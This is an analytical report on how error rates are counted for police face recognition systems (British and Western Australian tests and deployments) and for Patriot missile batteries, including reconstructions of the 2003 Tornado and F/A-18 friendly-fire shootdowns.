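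A group can be a minority in the gallery and still suffer most of the false positives. In NIST's example, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the algorithm wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of women and one in 10 million pairs of men. A thousand non-mated searches for women produce about 200 false positives, while the same number for men produce eight.

### The tests behind British police searches

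In August 2021 the Home Office funded the Metropolitan Police to test its face recognition, which used NEC's NeoFace algorithm. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023) covered live use, retrospective searches and searches that an officer starts by photographing someone on the street. According to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, the laboratory found no demographic variation in the retrospective or officer-initiated searches, and found settings for live use with no statistically significant difference between demographic groups.

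When a test produces few errors, finding "no statistically significant difference" between groups is weak evidence that their error rates are equal. With a watchlist of about 178,000 images, NeoFace made no false positives at thresholds of 0.64 or higher, and eight at thresholds from 0.60 to 0.62, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. At lower thresholds, Black subjects were more likely than Asian or White subjects to trigger a false positive. Eight false positives are too few to show whether error rates differ between groups. If the algorithm misidentified Black people at twice the rate of Asian or White people, eight false positives would on average split four, two and two, which could easily happen by chance even if the rates were equal.

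The Cognitec study, published by the government in December 2025, used the same 401 volunteers, a mix of actors, extras and police cadets. The gallery mixed their custody-style photographs with about 180,000 real ones from the Metropolitan Police, in equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. With no threshold, the algorithm put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 mated searches, so error rates could differ very little between groups. In two of the three exceptions the right person came second, and in the third the software could not process the photograph.

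The differences appeared once the testers applied a threshold:

| Group | Hit rate at 0.80 | False positive rate at 0.80 | Hit rate at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 99.2% | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 99.6% | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 99.4% | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 98.9% | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 98.6% | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 98.8% | 0.0% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the algorithm found at least 98.6 per cent of the people it should have found in every demographic group. But a search for a Black woman who was not in the gallery returned a wrong match, or false positive, one time in ten, compared with one in 1,000 for a White woman. By ethnicity alone, the false positive rate was 5.5 per cent for Black people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 0.04 per cent for White people. It was 3.8 per cent for women and 1.5 per cent for men. Among people under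 42 it ranged from 2.2 to 5.2 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent among older people. NIST, by contrast, reports more false positives among old people, but only a quarter of the British volunteers were over 42.

The Home Office summary reports a hit rate of over 99 per cent at the setting police used, and adds that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". These statements are compatible because the hit rate comes only from searches for people who are in the gallery, while the unequal false positives come from searches for people who are not. An algorithm could therefore find every wanted person in the gallery and still return an innocent lookalike whenever the wanted person was not in it.

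How limited the circumstances are depends on the threshold and on how many police searches are for people with no custody photograph. The summary does not give the threshold, but a hit rate over 99 per cent is consistent with the laboratory's results only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. At 0.75, the false positive rate was 38.5 per cent for Black women and 1.6 per cent for White men. At 0.70, the rates were 71.6 and 8.4 per cent.

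A stricter threshold of 0.90 removed the false positives in every group but created unequal hit rates of 97.9 per cent for Asian people, 91.3 for White people and 86.9 for Black people. The laboratory found these differences statistically significant. Black men had few false positives and also the lowest hit rate, which suggests that their scores tend to be low whether or not the match is right, and one fixed threshold cannot correct for that. The threshold also affects who is harmed, because a false positive harms an innocent person in the gallery, whereas a missed match usually benefits the suspect and harms the victim.

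Sampling error is large in the smaller groups. The 9.9 per cent rate for Black women comes from 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 5 to 15 per cent. The 0.04 per cent rate for White people probably reflects a single false match. The ratio between the two rates is therefore very uncertain, but the laboratory put the probability of so large a gap arising by chance below one in 1,000.

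The laboratory also estimated who would appear in police results if the people in probe images matched the people police arrest. By its arrest figures for the three ethnic groups, 69 per cent of probes would show White men, 7 per cent Asian men and 1 per cent Black women. At a threshold of 0.70, White men would make up 29 per cent of the top wrong candidates, Asian men 27 per cent and Black women 9 per cent. The laboratory notes that the mix of probes can matter more than algorithmic bias. Black women's share of the errors is indeed lower than the 37 per cent found when probes are evenly spread, but it is still about nine times their share of probes.

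A newer algorithm, from Idemia, did much better on a similar test. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* (2025) reported that it found every person it should have and made no false positives in any group at thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test confirms that the algorithm was selected for a new national service. Cognitec 5.5 dates from 2020, and the vendor says that later versions are less biased, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told MPs that the NEC test was "a snapshot of a single version of a single system", and the difference between the Cognitec and Idemia results supports his point.

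Live systems need their own test because cameras take many pictures of each passer-by. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) calculates its rates per recognition opportunity, so they are not directly comparable with the per-search rates above.

### What the laboratory leaves out

The volunteers' photographs were far better than most police evidence, which usually comes from CCTV, doorbell, dashcam or phone footage. Photographers retook images that were out of focus or showed closed eyes, and the eyes were about 200 pixels apart. In one US case, police arrested Christopher Gatlin after searching with a grainy image of a hooded, partly hidden face, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026).

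Poor images cause more misses. Underexposure can add to the misses for people with darker skin, and a camera angle that suits most people can fail for tall ones. The effect on false positives is less clear. NIST says that poor quality may widen or narrow the differences between groups, depending on the algorithm. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) found that in at least 5 per cent of images the scores were too weak to separate true matches from false ones, so a person had to judge. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributed its low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots taken with an attendant present. A threshold that worked on such images may reject most true matches from a street camera, and an operator who lowers it will get more false matches.

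The false positive rates also describe the software alone, before the operator and the investigating officer review each match. If these reviewers reject nearly all the wrong matches, the harm is much smaller than the rates suggest, but if they tend to accept them, the rates roughly reflect how many innocent people police investigate. The laboratory's data cannot show which is the case.

The least obvious difference between the test and real use is the gallery. The PND holds about 100 times as many images as the test gallery, and they are far from evenly split between groups. As a rough calculation, suppose that PND images divide between groups in the same way as arrests, that false matches occur only within a group, and that they increase with the number of images. Black women would then account for about 190,000 images, six times as many as in the test, and their false positive rate at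 0.80 would rise from 9.9 per cent to nearly half. White women would account for 2.5 million images, 84 times as many, and their rate would rise from 0.1 to about 8 per cent. The gap between the two rates would narrow from a hundredfold to sixfold. The 0.1 per cent rate is probably based on one error, and Cognitec's algorithm may not scale this way, so these numbers are only a reason to test with a full-size gallery.

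The same arithmetic makes a result of zero less reassuring. By the rule of three, no false positives in 3,914 searches is compatible with a true rate of one in 1,300, and the real uncertainty is greater because the searches involved only 401 people. With a gallery 100 times larger, that rate could rise to one in 13. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if it makes no false positives at the chosen threshold, so a system could pass this test and still produce unequal errors on the national database.

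NIST recommends that owners test the system they run, using bulk offline searches to get enough data, and set the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate. For the PND, that would mean searching all 19 million images with thousands of probes of people known to be absent from them, using street-camera pictures as well as portraits, and recording the results by group. The owner would need to repeat the calibration after any change of algorithm and as the gallery grows.

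## Counting errors once a system is in use

In a trial, the testers choose the targets and know what each one is. Once a missile battery or a camera van is in use, an assessor has only what the operators wrote down. The assessor has to judge how the errors were identified and choose what to divide them by, and that choice alone can change a published rate a thousandfold.

### Two Patriot shootdowns, three error rates

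US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). The general then commanding Fort Bliss, the Army's air defence base, found that rate unacceptable and asked for a study of how the crews worked.

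The Defense Science Board compared the same shootdowns with 41,000 coalition flights, which makes them very rare events. It also pointed out that about 60 Patriot units were in the theatre, so they had millions of chances to see a friendly aircraft. If every unit had seen every flight once, the total would have been about 2.5 million.

| Two errors divided by | Total | Rate | Question it answers |
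|---|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 11 | 18% | When a battery fires, how often is the target friendly? |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 | How risky is one flight? |
| Chances for a unit to see a flight | up to 2.5 million | 1 in 1.2 million | How often does a battery shoot down a friendly aircraft it could see? |

A pilot planning 30 missions needs the second rate, which puts the risk over the whole tour at about one in 680. An officer deciding whether batteries should fire automatically needs the first rate. The third rate mostly explains why the Defense Science Board was not surprised, because even a very unlikely failure will happen occasionally when there are so many chances for it.

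None of the three figures is precise. With two events in 11, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 2 to 52 per cent, and the rate per flight could be anywhere from one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. Those ranges assume that the engagements were independent, which is doubtful because every crew used the same software and had similar training.

Many of the 41,000 flights probably never came within range of a Patriot battery, so the risk to those that did was higher than one in 20,500, but the public summary doesn't give their number. The number of errors also depends on which incidents are counted. The Defense Science Board lists three friendly fire incidents involving Patriot, but in the third a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, so Patriot did not make the identification error. No public total includes friendly aircraft that the computer labelled as missiles but nobody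 fired at. Hawley writes that operational tests had already found such misclassifications, so the rate of wrong labels was very likely higher than the rate of shootdowns.

### When real targets are rare

The base rate affects Patriot's labels as it affects camera alerts. A hypothetical classifier that wrongly labels one friendly flight in 10,000 as hostile and never misses a real missile would produce about four false hostile labels over 41,000 flights. With the nine real missiles from Iraq, crews would see about 13 hostile labels, nearly a third of them wrong.

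If Iraq had fired 90 missiles at the defended areas instead of nine, the same classifier would have produced the same four false labels, but they would have made up about 4 per cent of all missile labels. With only nine real missiles, keeping wrong labels to one in 100 would require the classifier to make no more than one mistake in about 450,000 flights.

The Defense Science Board also argued that the largely automatic way crews operated Patriot would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were some 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. An assessor who wants to apply a rate from one war to another therefore needs the counts of friendly and enemy objects in both, as well as the percentage of engagements.

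### How the 1991 success rate fell

The two aircraft lost in 2003 left wreckage, so nobody doubted what they were. Establishing what happened to a missile that a battery fired at is much harder, and the best example is the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot was first used against missiles. The dispute was about hits rather than identification, but it involved the same problem of establishing ground truth.

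On 15 February 1991, during the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush told workers at a Raytheon plant making Patriot missiles that the system had intercepted 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles it had engaged. An Army general later explained to Congress that "intercepted" meant that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky. By that definition, a Scud could count as intercepted and still explode on its target.

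After the war the Army estimated that Patriot had succeeded in 80 per cent of engagements in Saudi Arabia and 50 per cent in Israel. In 1992 it lowered those figures to 70 and 40 per cent. Its analysts relied heavily on ground damage, and could credit Patriot with a success if a battery had fired at a Scud and little damage followed. But Scuds were inaccurate and sometimes failed to explode, so light damage is weak evidence that anything hit them. Better evidence was scarce, partly because US commanders in Saudi Arabia chose not to use Patriot's data recorders, fearing that the recorders could shut the system down.

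The General Accounting Office, which then audited federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the Army's evidence and reported in September 1992. The Army was highly confident of success in only about a quarter of Patriot engagements. The auditors found the strongest kind of evidence, such as Scud debris containing Patriot fragments or radar data showing debris in the air just after a Patriot exploded, in about 9 per cent, or roughly four engagements. In the other high-confidence cases, radar data showed the Patriot close to the Scud, which doesn't prove that it destroyed the warhead. The auditors concluded that the data needed to determine the success rate did not exist, so the 9 per cent figure should not be read as that rate.

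George Lewis and Theodore Postol, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied videotape shot by news crews, which the Army had not gathered as evidence. They went through it frame by frame to see where each Patriot exploded and whether a warhead went off on the ground a few seconds later. They concluded that Patriot had destroyed very few warheads and possibly none.

Defenders of the system, including some at Raytheon, objected that ordinary video, at 30 frames a second, may miss the instant of a hit because a Scud can travel about 70 metres between frames. This is a fair objection to using video to judge how near a Patriot came, but it matters less for footage of a warhead exploding on the ground afterwards. A panel of physicists that reviewed the debate for the American Physical Society largely sided with Lewis and Postol. Lewis and Postol's tapes did not cover every engagement,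 but if the true success rate had been 70 per cent, the news crews would have had to film an improbable run of failures.

Although the missiles had not changed, their published success rate fell from 98 per cent to somewhere between zero and 25 per cent, because with each revision analysts demanded more direct evidence that a warhead had been destroyed.

All of these percentages also count only the Scuds that Patriot engaged. On 25 February 1991, a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the software made the Patriot battery look for the missile in the wrong part of the sky, so it never fired. Because the battery did not engage the Scud, the worst failure of the war does not lower the success rate.

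### The 2003 count

The evidence from 2003 is better. Patriot fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, so no threatening missile is missing from the count of engagements. The Defense Science Board counted eight engagements as successes because enough other sensors had observed them, and judged the ninth a probable success. Hawley counts all nine as successes. The difference is small, but the Board's count is more useful because it separates the confirmed successes from the probable one.

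Better sensors were only part of the reason. The Scuds of 1991 tended to break up in flight, so the warhead fell among pieces of the missile's body, and it was hard to tell which piece a Patriot had hit. The Board noted that the Iraqi missiles of 2003 were slower and did not break up. That made them easier to hit and presumably made the results easier to judge.

Eight confirmed successes in nine are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 52 per cent, however good the sensors were. Outsiders also have to rely on the Board's account of what the sensors recorded, because its full report is secret.

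### Faces or alerts

Police forces that use live face recognition publish more than armies do. The police usually calculate the error rate by dividing false alerts by the number of faces scanned, while their critics divide by the total number of alerts.

According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), a summary of the London force's first annual report, cameras scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and raised 10 false alerts. The force gives the error rate as 0.0003 per cent of faces scanned. The summary doesn't give the share of alerts that were false, but other figures allow a rough estimate. The cameras led to 962 arrests, and a campaigner quoted in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) said that most people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. That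 implies at least 1,900 or so alerts, of which at most about 0.5 per cent were false.

Both rates have fallen sharply. In early 2020 the Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 faces at Oxford Circus and got eight matches, only one of them a person police wanted, according to *London's Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people's faces without their consent last week*. The other seven matches, or 87.5 per cent, were wrong. SW Londoner gives the same figure for 2020 and 0.56 per cent for 2025, so its percentages must be the share of alerts that were wrong.

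An assessor who wants the Metropolitan Police's figures for 2026 has to add them up from individual deployments. The force told Statewatch, a civil liberties group, that its next annual report would appear around October 2026, according to Statewatch's *England* (2026), but on 19 November the force's website still listed only the 2025 report. The force also publishes a table with a row for each deployment, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). The rows from 6 January to 16 October add up to 2,878 alerts from about 4.65 million faces, and police marked 17 of the alerts as false.

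Western Australia's police finished a five-month trial on 31 October 2026. They scanned 1,380,882 faces at 43 locations and reported nine incorrect alerts, which they described as an error rate of 0.00065 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). Civil Liberties Australia disputes how police calculated that rate, which divides the incorrect alerts by the number of faces scanned. There were 292 alerts in all, according to EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026). Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) puts the error rate per alert at 3.08 per cent, nearly 5,000 times the police figure.

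The table below adds the British Transport Police trial at London stations, where by June 2026 the only alert had been a false one.

| Deployment | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, early 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 814 | 87.5% |
| London, January to October 2026 | 4.65 million | 2,878 | 17 | 3.7 | 0.6% |
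| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1.38 million | 292 | 9 | 6.5 | 3.1% |
| London stations, to June 2026 | 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 100% |

The station cameras have the lowest rate of false alerts per face scanned, but the highest share of alerts that are false. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by September they had scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests that came directly from the system. That is a good result for commuters worried about wrongful stops, but not for police hoping to catch someone.

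Western Australia's alerts were about five times as likely to be false as London's. About a third of that gap, in proportional terms, comes from more false alerts per face (6.5 per million against 3.7). These rates are based on only nine and 17 false alerts, so the difference between them could be chance. The rest of the gap comes from London's cameras finding people far more often, with one alert for every 1,600 faces compared with one for every 4,700 in Western Australia. A force that uses its cameras where few wanted people go will have a larger share of false alerts even if its software is equally good.

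As part of Western Australia's trial, police used the cameras three times at the Perth Royal Show, an agricultural fair. They scanned 223,749 faces and got 15 alerts, or about one for every 15,000 faces. Bot Mutiny's account does not give the number of wrong alerts, but if there were just two, the error rate per alert would be 13 per cent.

### The size of the watchlist

A rate per face also doesn't account for the length of the watchlist, which affects false alerts just as the size of a gallery does. London's lists in 2026 held roughly 17,000 to 19,000 faces, so 4.65 million passers-by meant about 83 billion comparisons. Seventeen false alerts works out at about one for every five billion comparisons. With a list of 2,000, the same system would be expected to raise about 0.4 false alerts per million faces instead of 3.7, so the force could report a ninefold improvement without the system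 becoming more accurate.

Garbett (2026) writes in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that nearly every police watchlist has been longer than the one before it, and that at one deployment in July 2024 the list held nearly 50 faces for every face scanned. Garbett is a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the police to stop using the technology, but the complaint about longer lists has a statistical basis, because adding people who are unlikely to come near the cameras adds false alerts and hardly any true ones.

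Short deployments often produce no errors to count. The UK government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) covers cameras at the Welsh port of Holyhead, with watchlists of between 1,942 and 6,535 faces. The rows, which run into February 2026, add up to about 10,000 faces scanned and two alerts, both correct. The printed error rate of zero carries almost no information. At London's false alert rate, 10,000 faces would be expected to give 0.04 false alerts, so finding none was almost certain. Two correct alerts out of two could also easily come from a system whose alerts are wrong half the time.

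Two of the Holyhead rows also record an arrest on a sailing with no alerts. Either somebody made a clerical error or officers arrested people whom the software had not flagged. Either way, it would be a mistake to attribute every arrest at a deployment to the software.

### Who decides that an alert was true

The accuracy of the false alert counts depends on the police's own checks. London's table classes each alert as true or false, and as confirmed or unconfirmed. An alert presumably stays unconfirmed when officers did not establish who the person was, for example because they lost sight of them. The 2026 rows include 49 unconfirmed alerts that police classed as true.

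Another 13 alerts have no classification. Seven of them are from Bromley on 29 September, where the table has zeros in every true and false alert column although four of the alerts led to arrests. The row for Catford on 10 September classifies 14 alerts, 13 as true and one as false, but gives a total of 13. The false alert rate printed for Uxbridge on 1 October is 100 times too small. These look like manual data-entry errors, and they hardly change the totals.

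The unconfirmed alerts matter more, because if all 62 unconfirmed or unclassified alerts were false, London's error rate would be 2.7 per cent of alerts instead of 0.6. That assumption is extreme, since police checked more than 2,800 other alerts and found only 17 mistakes. But it gives an upper limit, which is more useful than a single figure that counts every doubtful alert as correct.

Unconfirmed cases made a far greater difference in London's early trials. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, of the University of Essex, observed six of the trials and analysed 42 matches in an independent study published in 2019. Officers judged 16 of the matches not credible, lost four people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Fourteen of those 22 were the wrong person, a figure that CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026) also cites.

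The stops were mistaken in 64 per cent of cases. Only eight of the 42 matches, or 19 per cent, were verified as correct, and this figure made headlines. The police said at the time that the system made a mistake with about one face in 1,000. All three figures can be right. The 19 per cent figure is the least informative about the software because it counts the four people lost in the crowd as failures, but it is still the best guide to how often a match led officers to the person they wanted.

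A "true" alert also means only that the person was on the list, not that police had a reason to arrest them. London's cameras led to 1,130 arrests in 2025, but police took no further action against another 925 people they stopped, according to Garbett. Few of the 925 were recognition errors. Some people are on watchlists because a court has placed conditions on them, and an officer may stop them, find that they are complying and let them go. Others may have been on the list because of out-of-date information, which would be an error in the wider system even though the software matched them correctly. The public figures do not separate these two groups, and police don't have to keep a record when they stop and speak to someone.

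Western Australia's results are similarly hard to break down. Police reported 122 arrests, contact with 146 registered sex offenders and 10 people found for welfare checks. If each outcome came from a different alert, these and the nine false alerts would account for 287 of the 292 alerts, but EconoTimes notes that police did not specify how outcomes and alerts were linked.

### Comparing the figures with one another

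Published summaries do not always agree, but readers can check them against the deployment table. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the force's head, Sir Mark Rowley, spoke of 12 false alerts "last year", while the annual report lists 10. Rowley probably meant the calendar year 2025, whereas the report covers the twelve months to September.

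The choice of period also affects how harmless the errors look. The force says that officers did not stop four of the 10 people in the report and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. In February 2024, seven months before the reporting year began, officers held Shaun Thompson, a volunteer with a knife-crime prevention group, for 30 minutes after a false alert near London Bridge.

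Statewatch writes that 1.7 million scans in London led to 44 arrests in the first four months of 2026. The Metropolitan Police's table lists 112 arrests in January alone, so the figure of 44 must be wrong or refer to something narrower. Statewatch is also wary of the force's claim that fixed cameras in a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, scanned almost half a million faces and raised one false alert. The force has not published its full evaluation. Its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) dates the pilot from October 2025 to March 2026. For January to March, the table lists 12 deployments at North End in Croydon, with about 262,000 faces, 161 alerts and one false alert. That fits the claim, although both counts of false alerts come from the same force, and both would miss any false alert that officers wrongly recorded as true.

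### Eight out of ten

Of the 10 people whom London's system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025, eight were Black. The force told the BBC that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant. Big Brother Watch called the figure disturbing.

Ten cases are few. Whether it is surprising that eight of them involved Black people depends on the share of Black people among those who walked past the cameras, which is another missing denominator. If that share had matched London's population, about 13.5 per cent, the odds against eight or more would be several hundred thousand to one. If it had been 40 per cent, the chance would be about 1 per cent. The result would fall within the usual limits of chance only if around half of the passers-by were Black.

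The force does tend to place its cameras in more diverse areas. Garbett counted 145 deployments in 2025 in wards where the White share was below the London average, and 86 in wards where it was above. But a share of one half across three million faces seems high. The force's statement would be easier to accept if the force had published the comparison it used. It deletes the biometric data of people who raise no alert, so it probably cannot count passers-by by ethnicity, but observers could produce an estimate by counting for a few hours at each site.

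### Planting volunteers to count the misses

The errors discussed so far are false positives. Neither London's table nor the Greater Manchester Police register counts the wanted people who walked past without an alert.

The station trial is hard to interpret for this reason. At the rate of correct alerts on London's streets, 330,000 faces would have produced about 200. The shortfall may have been because the watchlist was short, because wanted people avoid stations with police in them, or because the cameras were in poor light and the software missed almost everyone. The false alert rate would be equally low in all three cases.

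To measure how many people on a watchlist a system detects, a police force can add photographs of volunteers to the list, ask them to walk past the cameras among the public, and count how many raise an alert. Because the organisers know when each volunteer passed, they can tell whom the system missed, which they otherwise couldn't. The Metropolitan Police did this with staff during its early trials and said in 2020 that the system picked out about 70 per cent of the people on the list who walked past. In the National Physical Laboratory's later street tests, the figure was 89 per cent at a threshold of 0.60.

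Such a figure can be used to estimate roughly how many people the system misses in ordinary use. London's cameras raised 2,861 alerts in 2026 that police did not mark as false. If the system had found 89 per cent of the listed people who passed, it would have missed about 350. If it had found 70 per cent, it would have missed about 1,200. Neither estimate is reliable, because the force now uses a threshold of 0.64, which should miss more people than 0.60 would, and the 70 per cent figure came from older software. But they suggest the system misses many more people than it wrongly flags.

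A planted test has to resemble real use to be useful. The volunteers' watchlist photographs need to be as old and as poor in quality as the real ones. The volunteers should not look up at the camera, and they should pass at busy times as well as quiet ones. If the officers on the street do not know who the volunteers are, the test can also measure whether the officers act on a correct alert. The force has to remove the planted alerts from its statistics afterwards, or they will make the share of false alerts look smaller than it is.

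To measure a miss rate of about 10 per cent to within five percentage points, a force needs around 140 independent passes. Twenty volunteers walking past seven times each would give much less information than 140 volunteers walking past once, because someone whose photograph matches badly the first time will probably match badly again. To compare ethnic groups, the force would need about 140 volunteers in each.

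Even a well-run test measures only people who walk through the camera's view. London's police put up signs warning the public that the cameras are on. Volunteers will ignore the signs, but a wanted person who reads one may take another street, and no test can count that person as a miss.

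## Reconstructing a shootdown: the Patriot incidents of 2003

To reconstruct an error, an assessor puts the events in order, identifies the safeguard that should have stopped the error at each step, and looks for evidence of why it failed. The best public case is Tornado ZG710, the British aircraft that a US Patriot battery shot down over Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. (Some sources give the date as 22 March, because it was still that day in London.) The Ministry of Defence's published summary is detailed enough to follow the aircraft from its last ground check to the missile launch.

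### The Tornado, step by step

ZG710 was the second of two Tornados returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base. Before the flight, ground crew found its identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder working. As procedures required, they checked only Mode 4, the encrypted mode, although coalition aircraft also used the unencrypted Mode 1. A British missile unit that regularly challenged departing aircraft did not report ZG710 or log a fault. McCarthy (2013) suggests in the MIT thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that the unit's equipment may have failed, or that the unit may not have challenged the aircraft or may have missed its failure to reply. The Royal Air Force board of inquiry found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any challenge during the mission.

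The cockpit should have warned the crew of an IFF failure. The navigator checked the IFF switches at the right times, and they were in the correct position. But the board learned that the cockpit might not show certain power failures, and it considered a power failure the most likely reason the IFF did not respond. The air force had procedures for flying with a broken IFF, but the crew thought theirs was working and had no reason to use them.

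The pilot then began to descend towards the base at the published speed and height. McCarthy describes this as a combat landing, in which an aircraft stays high until it is close to the runway and then dives. The people who wrote the procedure had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries or the areas their missiles covered.

The descent matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These criteria were broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The board thought they should have been "much tauter" and based on what Iraq was known to have. The crew's display now showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

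The battery challenged the track and got no reply. That must have looked like confirmation of the track's label, but it was weak evidence because the lack of a reply was already one of the criteria for that label. The battery also had no Mode 1 codes loaded, so it could recognise a friend only through Mode 4. McCarthy treats Mode 1 as a second check that would have made up for the lack of a Mode 4 reply, but a power failure may well have stopped the transponder from answering in either mode.

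The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which McCarthy judges too slow to settle the question in time. They also lacked the data link that would have shown them what other units knew about the airspace. The other Tornado had a working IFF, according to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, so a crew with that information might have noticed that the "missile" was following a friendly aircraft home.

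The crew's training inclined them to fire. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on false alarms or on the weapons Iraq had. Flight International (2004) calls the operators newly trained, while the Ministry of Defence describes them as fully trained, and both may be right. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

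The last safeguard was the rules of engagement, which let the battery fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. The crew followed them. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both men on board instantly.

In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriot batteries were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the skies. According to the Defense Science Board, the batteries had no air defence role in Iraq, only a missile defence role and the right to protect themselves against anti-radiation missiles. An aircraft mislabelled as a missile therefore became a target that the rules allowed crews to destroy, even though they had no mission to attack aircraft.

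### Which safeguard would have saved the aircraft?

Listing failed safeguards does not show how much each one mattered. For that, the assessor asks what would probably have happened if each had worked and everything else had stayed the same. The British board expressed different degrees of confidence about this:

| If this had been in place | What the board thought would have followed |
|---|---|
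| A Mode 4 reply | The computer would not have labelled the aircraft a missile, and the battery would not have fired |
| A delay before firing | The computer would probably have changed the label |
| A wider picture of the airspace | The crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
| Mode 1 codes in the battery | The accident would have been less likely |
| Approach procedures that allowed for the batteries | The aircraft might have taken a different route |
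| Tighter missile criteria | The board called the broad criteria a contributory factor but gave no estimate of their effect |

The transponder fault can reasonably be called the decisive failure, because a Mode 4 reply was the only safeguard the board was sure would have prevented the shootdown. But aircraft equipment breaks in every war, and the other safeguards exist for when a transponder fails. To prevent another shootdown, it is more useful to ask why a single transponder fault was enough to get the aircraft shot down.

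### The F/A-18 that looked like a ballistic missile

On 2 April, ten days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot battery near Karbala in central Iraq killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The evidence is much thinner than for the Tornado. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports that Central Command, which ran the war, took more than 20 months to release a summary. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television report by a journalist who had been embedded with the battalion, states that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working.

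CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses US military operations, found that an E-3C radar aircraft had tracked White's F/A-18 and another and reported both as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them, but it classified them as unknown and did not connect its tracks with those from the E-3C, so the friendly identification never reached the Patriot crew.

One battery then reported White's aircraft to the battalion's command centre as a ballistic missile, and the command centre made the same mistake. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also saw a missile and concluded that it was the target. The Washington Post explains that each report made the operators more confident in the others.

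The three matching reports were probably not independent, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software procurement contributes to military accidents, describes how Patriot radars that stood close together and followed the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks, or ghost tracks. Radars affected by the same interference would tend to make the same error.

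After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before the system could fire. Hawley, who later studied the shootdowns for the Army, writes that the tactical director at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The safeguard depended on the director remembering, under pressure, that making the launchers ready would amount to an order to fire.

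Riggs describes another check, a tab that would have shown whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the battery fired before anyone used it. Minutes later, a second battery about 100 miles to the south faced a similar choice when the other F/A-18 also appeared as a ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time, examined the flight data and held fire.

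That comparison is the best evidence that checking the data could have saved White, since the two batteries had the same kind of equipment and saw the same kind of false label, but it comes from unnamed sources. Riggs's Army sources also said the Tornado had appeared as a cruise missile, which conflicts with the British inquiry, so their details about the F/A-18 may be wrong too.

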